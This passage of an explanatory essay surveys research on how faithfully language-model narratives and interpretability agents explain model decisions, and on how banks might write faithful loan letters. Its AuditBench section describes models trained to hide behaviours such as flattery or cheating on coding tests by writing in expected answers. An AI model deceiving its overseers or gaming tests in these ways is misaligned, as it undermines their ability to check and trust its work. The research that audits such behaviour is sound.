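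Only three of the 25 clusters listed for this question changed Austin's probability by more than five points. A reader couldn't guess which three from the labels, since "Dallas Texas" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids" sound equally important. A narrative that gave each cluster one accurate sentence would have the same fault as the bank's letter and would distract the reader with many more minor factors.

The result of an intervention on one question can also fit more than one label. The result for "Dallas Texas" would fit "cities in Texas" just as well, and a question about Houston would help distinguish the two. Testing a second question can strengthen a label considerably. When the researchers asked about Georgia, the model's most likely answer was "Georgia" with any cluster switched off except the one labeled "state name bias". Switching off that cluster made "Atlanta" the most likely answer.

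The labels can also be much tidier than the descriptions they are based on. The best-scoring description of the Dallas cluster's inputs includes Dallas, Virginia Beach and the phrase "hard drinks". Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the labels under instructions to be as specific as possible and to produce a coherent phrase. The resulting label smooths over the variety in the description, although in this case the intervention supports the label.

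In other cases the tidying went wrong. Arora and colleagues print two sets of labels for the same clusters. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other. Only one of the three questions in the intervention tests involved this cluster, and it was about California, so "Los Angeles California" is probably the better label. A reader who saw only "state tokens" would think the cluster had a general role.

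A label can also be too narrow. In another dataset, where all the texts concerned medication, one cluster received the label "urgent medication reminders". Arora and colleagues infer that the cluster has a more general role in following instructions, partly because it acts mainly at the last position before the model's reply. The label probably mentions medication because every text was about it, so the data offered no way to separate the topic from the general role.

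### Making the graph tell a story

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each component from examples of text that activate it, then reads the descriptions and sorts them into groups. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. It missed the relevant components in two of the remaining three, and the graph for the third contained none. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups reflect something the model being studied uses.

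But the instructions favour this kind of result. GPT-5 mini is given the question and the three likeliest next words, and is told to produce "a cohesive attribution graph". It has to drop any group with no clear connection to the question's chain of reasoning or the predicted answer, and set aside almost all components that respond to grammar or to the question's format. If a model got some of its answers partly from the form of the question, the finished graph would probably not show it.

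The usual scores would not reveal such a loss. On 15 graphs, a final clean-up pass reduced the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3 and the number of grouped components from 250 to 208, but a language model could match a group's description to one of its members in 93.4% of cases, up from 92.3%. This score measures how recognisable the remaining groups are, so it can't be used to tell whether a dropped group mattered.

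Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores each component's layer and position and the links between components. When they tried it on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found.

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, had a language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, write full narratives about such graphs and then split them into separate claims. Code checked the claims about numbers and connections against the graph, while Qwen judged the more general ones, such as "Early layers handle syntax." Of 308 claims about circuits, 297 passed.

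This is a good result for accuracy, but it has the same limit as checking the bank's letter one sentence at a time. Eidt and Feldhus describe how a model completes "The capital of France is" as "a systematic buildup from basic grammar to sophisticated geographical knowledge". Each component may have the stated role, but the impression of steady progress depends on which components the writer picks from each layer.

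### Right about the task, wrong about the parts

To measure how often such accounts are right, researchers need models whose inner workings they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small circuits containing 163 components between them. Earlier researchers had trained each circuit to follow a known program. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. In its circuit, one component detects each "x" and another combines the results into a running fraction.

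HyVE is an *agent*, a language model that can run code and decide what to do next. For each component, it records how the component behaves, proposes a role and tests the proposal by intervening. If the test fails, it revises the proposal, for up to three rounds. Finally, it describes every component and the task as a whole.

| Language model running HyVE | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions |
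|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.25 | 25% |

Two language models judged every description, and the lower score counted. A partly correct component description earned half a point, while a task description was either right or wrong. So at most 59% of Gemini's component descriptions were fully correct, though it described 83% of the tasks correctly.

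HyVE's overall description of a circuit can be better than its descriptions of the components because HyVE also receives examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs. Anyone who saw a few lines like "c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3" might guess the task without looking inside. The researchers saw this happen when they gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the model. In another 12, it observed the components but did not intervene on them. Overall, it still described the task correctly in 77% of cases, as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but its component descriptions were worse.

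A confident summary can also hide weak findings. If none of HyVE's three proposals for a component passes its test, the system keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation and still uses it in the summary. A mistake about one component may also leave the overall description unchanged, since an agent can be wrong about which part detects the letter "x" and still be right that the circuit computes a fraction.

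The experiments inside the circuits still helped, since without the testing stage, correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude. But a reader who knows the task can confirm only the summary, and may then trust the component descriptions too much. Similarly, a rejected applicant can confirm that the bank refused the loan without knowing whether its reasons were correct.

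Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's. Gemini often treated a component's activity as a cause of the answer because the two matched, even where interventions showed little effect, and so exaggerated the importance of minor components. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the three models, but it shows that the best performer on small artificial circuits can do badly on a natural one.

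### Remembering the answer

A correct explanation may also come from the language model's memory. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that human researchers had already explained. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations came fairly close to the published ones.

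One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without any experiments, it listed the components by layer and number and gave their published roles. The explanations from its analysis had looked like independent work because it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of them avoided the published terms and contained mistakes.

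Claude didn't appear to have memorised the other circuits, but it could often guess plausible roles. For a task about which object is in which box, it came up with a procedure much like the published one. Most people could probably guess roughly how a program would solve that task, so agreement with the published explanation is weak evidence that an agent used its experiments.

To test whether Claude used the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results for the Mary-and-John circuit with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. So Claude did depend on the evidence, since memory alone would have kept its accuracy high throughout. Its accuracy may have held up at lower levels of noise because it filled gaps from memory, or because it recognised the real pattern through the noise.

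The published explanations are not always a reliable standard. In one of the circuits, researchers had described a component as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that gave a more qualified description could lose marks for disagreeing with an oversimplified label.

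Khan and colleagues left the Mary-and-John task out of their benchmark because of the risk of memorisation. Another solution would be to generate each explanation twice, once from the real results and once from shuffled ones, and trust only the statements that change. Lukassen and colleagues ran a similar test by removing attributions from the prompt, but they compared the explanations' quality scores instead of their content.

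### Evidence that agents ignore or misread

Even when a tool supplies the right evidence, an agent may not use it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, and not to admit it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, then had ten guesses to identify each behaviour. When it could only use ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

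Some extra tools did not help, even when they gave the agent relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. In the simplest case, the agent does not use the tool. For example, one tool let the agent prompt the target model to continue raw text, which often reveals what the model learned in training. In two thirds of the runs that offered this tool, the agent never used it.

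In other cases the agent relied too much on what it received. One tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations between the target model and an automated tester called Petri, selected using Petri's scores for how concerning and bizarre each conversation was. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents without them, and in half of the runs with summaries, the agent asked about ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation. The overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

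The effect varied greatly by behaviour. With the summaries, the agent identified models that gave in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. The emphasis of the summaries seems to have changed what the agent looked for.

Agents also misread clear evidence. One target model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a well-known fault in language models, so this may be another case of agents relying on their expectations over the evidence. The wrong label also leaves out the most informative detail, that the enthusiasm grew over time.

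Agents could also fail to follow up on evidence from inside the models. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that reads internal features found one about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking an idea against evidence is easier than thinking of the right idea.

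The same tool did help with some models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. A more capable agent might also use its tools better. For now, a list of an agent's tools is poor evidence that its written conclusions reflect the results those tools produced.

### Faithful to the scores but wrong about the model

SHAP, the method behind most of the loan tables, can also score the features inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether those scores match what the features do, using GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and sentences from film reviews. A separate network divided the activity in one layer of GPT-2 into 32,768 features.

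The researchers trained two small classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to divide the predictions among the features. They then changed features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If SHAP's scores describe GPT-2, features with large scores should have large effects in the direction the scores indicate.

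For the more flexible classifier, SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but much less with the measured effects. Across 116 features, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effects was 0.28. Its correlation with their direction was −0.16, which was not significantly different from zero. Even a narrative with perfect sign accuracy would therefore give readers no reliable information about which way each feature pushed GPT-2.

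SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions tested GPT-2, so their different results don't mean that SHAP miscalculated. A classifier may learn that a feature often accompanies positive reviews even if GPT-2 makes little use of that feature when predicting the next word. A report that presented these features as the basis for GPT-2's output would be wrongly applying an explanation of the classifiers to GPT-2.

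The finding doesn't apply directly to Arora and colleagues' graphs, because their scores come from the language model itself. But those scores are also approximations, and agreement between several attribution methods would not be enough to confirm them. Interventions are a better check, and Arora and colleagues reported them in full for only three of their questions about capitals.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create changes in sentiment with a known cause. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the affected features from others fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the score was 0.52, although GPT-2's preference shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases. The effect of a deletion may be spread over many features that each change too little to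 stand out.

These results come from one layer of one small, old model, and some of the correlations depended on which features the researchers sampled. They are still a good reason to be careful with negative findings. If a table of SHAP scores shows no important feature, a narrative can faithfully report that "no single feature explains the change", but if it adds "so the deleted word had no effect", it goes beyond the table and is probably wrong.

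## Design choices that keep emphasis tied to the evidence

Developers can make some choices about selection, order and wording in code before the language model writes, limit the model's remaining choices while it writes, and check the text afterwards. Several of the methods below come from related tasks, such as diagnosing server failures and listing flights, so the case for using them in explanations is partly indirect.

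### Before writing: rank the evidence in code

If code picks the factors and sorts them by size, the model can't overlook a large factor in the middle of a long table. A shorter table also gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial assistant that finds flights bookable with airline points. In one, the language model received every flight and wrote out the rows that matched a follow-up request, such as "only afternoon departures". In the other, the model only turned the request into filter settings, and code picked and displayed the rows.

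With the code filter, the system answered 92.3% of 339 follow-up requests correctly, compared with 45.7% without it. When row order mattered, its answers were exactly right 94.2% of the time with the filter and 51.8% without it. Hoang also tested the models on shortened versions of six long flight lists. Without the filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83% of the time with five rows and 6% with 100. Stronger models could handle longer tables. GPT-4o mini became unreliable before tables reached 10 rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro remained reliable up to at least 198.

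The scoring was strict, since one missing row made the whole answer wrong. A loan letter also doesn't copy out a table, so the thresholds don't apply to it. But a bank whose model uses fifty inputs has no reason to make a language model search them all when a few lines of code can find the largest three.

Code can also rank evidence that doesn't come with attributions. Begleiter, Egert Berg and colleagues (2026), in *Loom*, describe a system that Nvidia uses to find the causes of failures in its data centres. Small programs each look for one symptom, such as an overloaded processor, and report it in a sentence with the relevant names and figures filled in. Code converts each sentence $i$ into an embedding $e_i$ and gives it a starting weight based on how reliable experts consider that program. It then repeats two steps until the weights settle:

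$$c = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{w}_i e_i}{\sum_i \tilde{w}_i}, \qquad w_i = \text{sim}(e_i, c)$$

The first step finds $c$, the weighted average of all the embeddings. The second gives each sentence a new weight $w_i$, its cosine similarity to $c$. The symbol $\tilde{w}_i$ denotes the weight divided by the number of programs with nearly the same description, so that duplicates don't dominate. The language model receives the top sentences in order, with instructions to give earlier ones more prominence, copy technical details exactly and not mention the weights.

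Begleiter and colleagues tested the two adjustments on 136 failures in a banking system.

| Weights updated | Duplicates reduced | Fully correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 53 |
| No | Yes | 45 |
| Yes | No | 61 |
| No | No | 48 |

Updating the weights helped in both comparisons, by 8 and 13 diagnoses. Reducing duplicates hurt in both, because it pushed whole families of causes off the list. This is a caution for banks that group related inputs, although their arithmetic is different. Loom divides the weight of its duplicates, but five attributions for late payments are separate shares of one prediction, so code should add them up.

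Loom's weights measure agreement, not the size of an effect. In one published example, the eight sentences that reached the model had weights between 0.852 and 0.898. The top one described a processor that had been almost fully loaded for several minutes, which was the real cause. The other seven came from an unreliable program that suggests many possible causes for any server under strain. The evidence for the top sentence was much stronger than the weights suggest, and a model that follows only the order of the sentences can't distinguish a large gap in evidence from a small one.

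A correct list also doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On another dataset, the true cause was on the list in 70% of cases, but the model chose it in only 29%. These tests scored the diagnosis, not the prose, so they don't show whether Loom's reports give each finding the right prominence. Building each set of programs took an engineer about a week, but Loom needs only one language model call and about 22 seconds per failure, compared with about 62 calls and nearly ten minutes for an agent that investigates freely.

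### Marking ties and doubt

Sorting introduces an error when two factors are nearly equal, because a list has to put one of them first. Code can prevent this by labelling the pair as a tie, so that the language model can call them "about equally important". The code can also recalculate each attribution several times and include the range of results, which takes computing time but no extra calls to the language model.

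There is little evidence on how well such labels work. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) generated reports on cyberattacks from the output of a defence system that estimates how far an attack has progressed. The researchers included the probability of the most likely stage in the prompt so that the wording would be more cautious when that probability was low. Without it, the share of claims supported by the evidence fell from 0.92 to 0.90, but this score would barely reflect whether the reports expressed suitable uncertainty.

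### Withholding what the predictor did not use

An input that the predictor never used can't have influenced its decision, so a bank might reasonably leave it out of the prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that withholding protected attributes such as race, sex and health removed most of the differences between social groups in tone and in which facts the narratives mentioned. These differences, such as the disclaimers that non-white law-school applicants received more often, came mainly from the labels for those attributes.

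Withholding the protected attributes did not fix reversed directions, because those errors came from other values in the profile, such as a short work history, which stayed in the prompt. Withholding them could also cause new errors. For women who had been refused promotion, GPT-4o mini got 95.6% of the values right when the prompt included the protected attributes. Without them, it got 84.2% right, because it more often replaced real values with invented ones.

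Some differences in tone also remained. Ministral 14B wrote more negatively about women's loan applications than men's even when the prompt labelled the women as men. Van den Bulck and colleagues found significant differences between groups unless they both withheld the attributes and used one of the two most expensive models. With 100 people per dataset, they could have missed small differences. Withholding attributes also makes explanations less personal, and a medical explanation may need to mention age or sex to make sense.

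### During writing: rules for rank and direction

The easiest measure is to tell the model what to emphasise. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared two prompts. The short one contained all the data and asked for a narrative. The long one also explained SHAP and set rules, including one to make each factor's rank and direction clear to the reader. Four language models each wrote 60 narratives with each prompt.

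| Measure | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 64% to 80% | 82% to 93% |
| Sign accuracy | 77% to 92% | 96% to 99% |
| Value accuracy | 94% to 97% | 96% to 99% |

Rank accuracy rose by 13 to 19 points for every model, and the model with the lowest score gained the most. Accuracy on values hardly changed, since the models already copied them well.

The long prompt differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rule about rank and direction contributed. The rule also leads the model to write phrases like "the most important factor", so some of the gain may come from clearer wording rather than a better order, though applicants would benefit from clearer wording too.

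Rules take almost no effort to add, but many errors remain. Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompt had a similar rule, and ranking mistakes were still common.

### Letting code fill in the figures

When a model retypes figures, it can change them without anyone noticing. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (ICML 2026), an earlier study of the travel assistant, measured how often this happens. The model received a list of flights and only had to present it. In 50 queries for each of three text formats, 11% to 13% of the cells were wrong. Times changed, names got shorter and rows disappeared, but the software reported no error.

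Letters explaining a decision contain far fewer figures, and models usually copy them correctly, but one wrong loan length could mislead an applicant badly.

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes SymGen, in which the model writes the name of the cell that contains a figure instead of retyping the figure, as in "You have `savings_amount` in savings." Code then looks up the cell and prints "You have €400 in savings." A reader who hovers over the figure can see where it came from.

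The model can still name the wrong cell, but in summaries of basketball games, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right one for more than 99.5% of references. Searching the table for matching figures after the text was finished found the right cell only 35% to 46% of the time, because many cells contain the same number.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also asked 60 people to check summaries against the table. Some summaries contained a figure from the wrong cell. People with the links decided 20% faster, but were no better at spotting errors. They also felt 5% more confident in their answers, which is a slight worry.

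On the basketball data, the method's summaries also usually resembled human-written ones a little less than ordinary output did. A variant in which the model writes normal prose first and then adds the cell names did better, but needs about twice as much text. Both models are from 2023, and newer ones would probably lose less quality.

### Correct cells and wrong emphasis

SymGen would not have improved the invented bank's misleading letter, where every figure was already right. Every link would have led to the correct cell, but savings would still have come first and taken up most of the text. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues themselves warn that the text around a correct reference may be wrong.

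Code can also check statements that go beyond single cells. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to write statements about tables using words such as "all", "most" and "no". Each model then wrote a short program to test each of its statements, given only the column headings, and the researchers ran the programs on the full table. Llama 3.1 8B referred only to things in the table, yet just 48.7% of its statements were true. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, was the most accurate, and human annotators agreed with the results of its programs 97.5% of the time.

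A bank could use such programs to test claims about importance. "The length of your loan counted for more than everything else combined" is true of the invented applicant, since 20 is more than 18. But "Most of the factors raised your risk" would also pass, because three of the five did, even though it doesn't show which one mattered. A letter whose claims all pass can still mislead because of which true claims it includes.

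One way to avoid this is to have code supply both the figures and the words that convey emphasis. The model would then write sentences around fixed phrases such as "counted most" and "slightly raised", as in the worked example below.

### After writing: extract, compare and revise

Once an extractor has turned a letter back into a table, code can list the errors and send them to the writer for another try. He and Martens built such a system in March 2026 and divided the work among up to four roles:

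- **Narrator:** a language model that writes and revises the text.
- **Faithful Evaluator:** an extractor, followed by code that lists which factors have the wrong rank, direction or value.
- **Faithful Critic:** a language model or a set of rules that turns this list into instructions, such as moving a sentence or reversing a direction.
- **Coherence Agent:** a language model that suggests how to make the text flow better, without seeing the attributions.

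All the systems started from the same 100 narratives, which an older DeepSeek model had written. The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every language-model role.

| Feedback to the Narrator | Narratives with errors at the start | After one revision | After two | Final rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of errors | 30 | 6 | 3 | 99.0% |
| List and instructions from a model | 30 | 13 | 9 | 96.0% |
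| List and instructions from rules | 30 | 10 | 8 | 96.0% |
| Model's instructions and coherence advice | 30 | 20 | 28 | 86.0% |
| Rules' instructions and coherence advice | 30 | 22 | 25 | 87.8% |

Rank accuracy was 90.5% before any revision, and revising with the Coherence Agent's advice lowered it. For example, the agent might suggest discussing two similar factors together, which can put factors out of rank order. The comparison with systems that lacked this agent is a little unfair, because those systems stopped revising a narrative once it had no errors, while the others kept going. Still, a bank that wants smoother prose should recheck the emphasis after every style edit.

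The bare list of errors worked best for Claude, which could find the right answer in its original prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, however, left 14 faulty narratives when it received only the list and 5 when a model added instructions. In 10 of the 14, the list had not made clear what to change.

Detailed instructions can also prevent a correction. The student narrative that introduced its least important factor with "most critically" already had its factors in the right order. The system found this emphasis error but could only repair errors of order. The Critic's instructions to the Narrator were to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, so the Narrator left the text as it was.

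### Can the checker miss what the writer missed?

In most of these experiments, one language model revised the text, extracted the ranking and scored the result, so the three steps may share blind spots. For example, a narrative might mention a student's lack of family support without making clear whether it raised or lowered the prediction. The extractor might then record a negative effect based only on the common assumption that family support helps. If the table also had a negative sign for that feature, the vague sentence would pass.

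He and Martens examined the errors that the system reported, but did not search the remaining narratives for errors it had missed. They argued that such misses are rare, citing the 2024 test with shuffled evidence. But the errors in that test were obvious, and an error that remains after two revisions is more likely to be small. The final count of three is therefore the number of narratives that Claude still flagged as wrong, and the true number could be higher or lower.

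Using several extractors helps only if the extra ones are good. When He and Martens replaced the single extractor with a vote among five language models, the best Claude system went from three faulty narratives to one, but the best DeepSeek system went from five to nine. DeepSeek was the strongest extractor on difficult texts, and weaker models could outvote it. Using an extractor from a different developer, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, is a simpler safeguard.

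A bank can estimate its miss rate by regularly mixing letters with known errors into the letters it checks. Some of the errors should be subtle, such as calling the main factor "minor" in a letter that lists the factors in the right order, since a checker that catches only shuffled tables would give false reassurance.

The rule for accepting a letter also affects emphasis. Phan and colleagues regenerate a report if the evidence supports fewer than 80% of its claims, and removing this check lowered average faithfulness from 0.92 to 0.86. But the check counts every claim equally, so a letter with nine correct details and the wrong main reason would score 90% and pass. To protect emphasis, it would be safer to reject any letter that gets the largest factor wrong, however accurate the rest is.

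### Putting the evidence next to the prose

A bank can also give the applicant the table itself, which the software should display directly, without passing it through the language model. In Hoang's ICML study, sending the flight data to the screen separately kept every cell intact and was 3.8 times as fast as having the model write a table in plain text. In the later study, for tables of more than 100 rows, each correct answer cost $2.53 when the model rewrote the rows and about $0.012 when it didn't.

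For the loan applicant, a chart with five bars and five numbers would be enough. Someone who read the misleading letter next to a chart with loan length at the top would have a chance to notice the mismatch, even if every automatic check had missed it.

It is hard to know how many applicants would notice. The people who checked basketball summaries had the full table and were paid extra for correct answers, but easier access to the right cell didn't help them find more errors. Many people also misread SHAP plots. Showing the evidence probably helps most when someone other than the applicant reads it, such as an adviser, a journalist or a regulator.

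### The loan letter, repaired

Suppose the invented bank combines these measures. The thresholds below are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

Code adds factors from the largest attribution to the smallest, ignoring signs, until they cover at least 85% of the total. Loan length and savings cover 29 of the 38 points, or 76%. Enquiries bring this to 34 points, or 89%, so code stops at three factors. Because all three count against the applicant, another rule requires a closing sentence on the omitted factors, so that the applicant learns what helped.

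Code then chooses the strength words. An effect of 15 points or more is "greatly", 7 to 15 is "moderately", and anything smaller is "slightly". These limits are in points of risk because, if they were shares of the total, the largest factor would always "greatly" affect the result, even if it had moved the estimate by only half a point. Factors within 1 point of each other would count as tied, but none of the top three are that close. If repeated calculations put housing anywhere between −3 and +1, the code prevents the writer from saying whether housing raised or lowered the estimate.

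| Factor | Attribution | Place in the letter | Required wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | +20 | First paragraph | "counted most", "greatly raised" |
| Savings | +9 | Second paragraph | "came second", "moderately raised" |
| Enquiries | +5 | Third paragraph | "came third", "slightly raised" |
| Employment | −3 | Closing sentence | "slightly lowered" |
| Housing | −1 | Closing sentence | "made little difference" |

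The language model receives this plan and the names of the cells it may use, and writes the rest. After code has filled in the figures, the letter might read:

> The length of your loan counted most and greatly raised your estimated risk of default. You asked for 48 months, whereas approved applicants borrow for 24 months on average. If 48 months is wrong, please tell us. Your savings came second and moderately raised your risk. You have €400, compared with an average of €3,000 among approved applicants. Your recent credit enquiries came third and slightly raised your risk. Lenders checked your record three times in six months. Your long employment slightly lowered your risk, and your housing made little difference.

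It is 104 words long, almost the same length as the misleading letter. It spends 50 words on loan length, 21 on savings and 20 on enquiries. These are 55%, 23% and 22% of the words on the top three factors, compared with 59%, 26% and 15% of the three factors' combined attribution.

The bank then runs four checks. The table below compares the repaired letter with the misleading one and with a version of the misleading letter that moves the sentence about loan length to the top.

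| Check | Misleading letter | Loan sentence moved to the top | Repaired letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors in the right order, apart from ties | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Required strength words present | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Distance between word shares and attribution shares at most 0.20 | Fail (0.44) | Fail (0.44) | Pass (0.07) |
| At least one factor in the applicant's favour | Fail | Fail | Pass |

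If a letter fails, the writer gets the list of errors and two more attempts. If both attempts fail, the bank sends a letter from a template.

The four checks can miss emphasis that comes from word choice. If the model had written "You have a worryingly low €400", the letter would still pass all four, although the applicant might now worry most about savings. The bank could ban alarming words, but no list will include every phrase that overemphasizes something. The bank would also have to test the 0.20 limit on readers, because nobody has shown how large a distance people notice.

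### Does the language model still earn its place?

By this point, code has set the factors, their order, the figures and most of the important words. The language model adds only a few linking sentences, and each one could reintroduce the emphasis error. The bank could get nearly the same letter from a plain template. With five factors that can each raise or lower the risk, a person would need to write only ten short sentences, plus the phrases for ranking and strength.

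The template shown earlier, which printed the points for each factor, already does well on these checks. It puts the factors in the right order and includes both factors that lowered the risk. In its ranking sentence, the distance between word shares and attribution shares is about 0.13. It has no strength words, but an applicant who can see "20 percentage points" next to "9" doesn't need them, so the template is the better choice for an ordinary loan refusal.

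Templates are less suitable when the evidence varies from case to case. Phan and colleagues compared DeepFaith with a template on 200 reports of complex cyberattacks. The template mentioned events that had not happened at a rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.4% for a language model without structured evidence. But it missed critical evidence at a rate of 22.5%, because its fixed fields had no room for it. The researchers also scored 28% of the template's claims as unsupported, which is hard to reconcile with a program that copies its fields from the evidence, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

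Loom is a compromise for such cases. Engineers write a template for each finding, code fills in the templates and ranks the findings, and the language model only joins them. When Begleiter and colleagues replaced Claude 4.6 with Llama 3.1 8B for that last step, the number of correct diagnoses fell only from 53 to 48. A bank could therefore run a small model on its own computers and keep applicants' records away from outside companies. It would still need to check directions carefully, since small models often reverse them.
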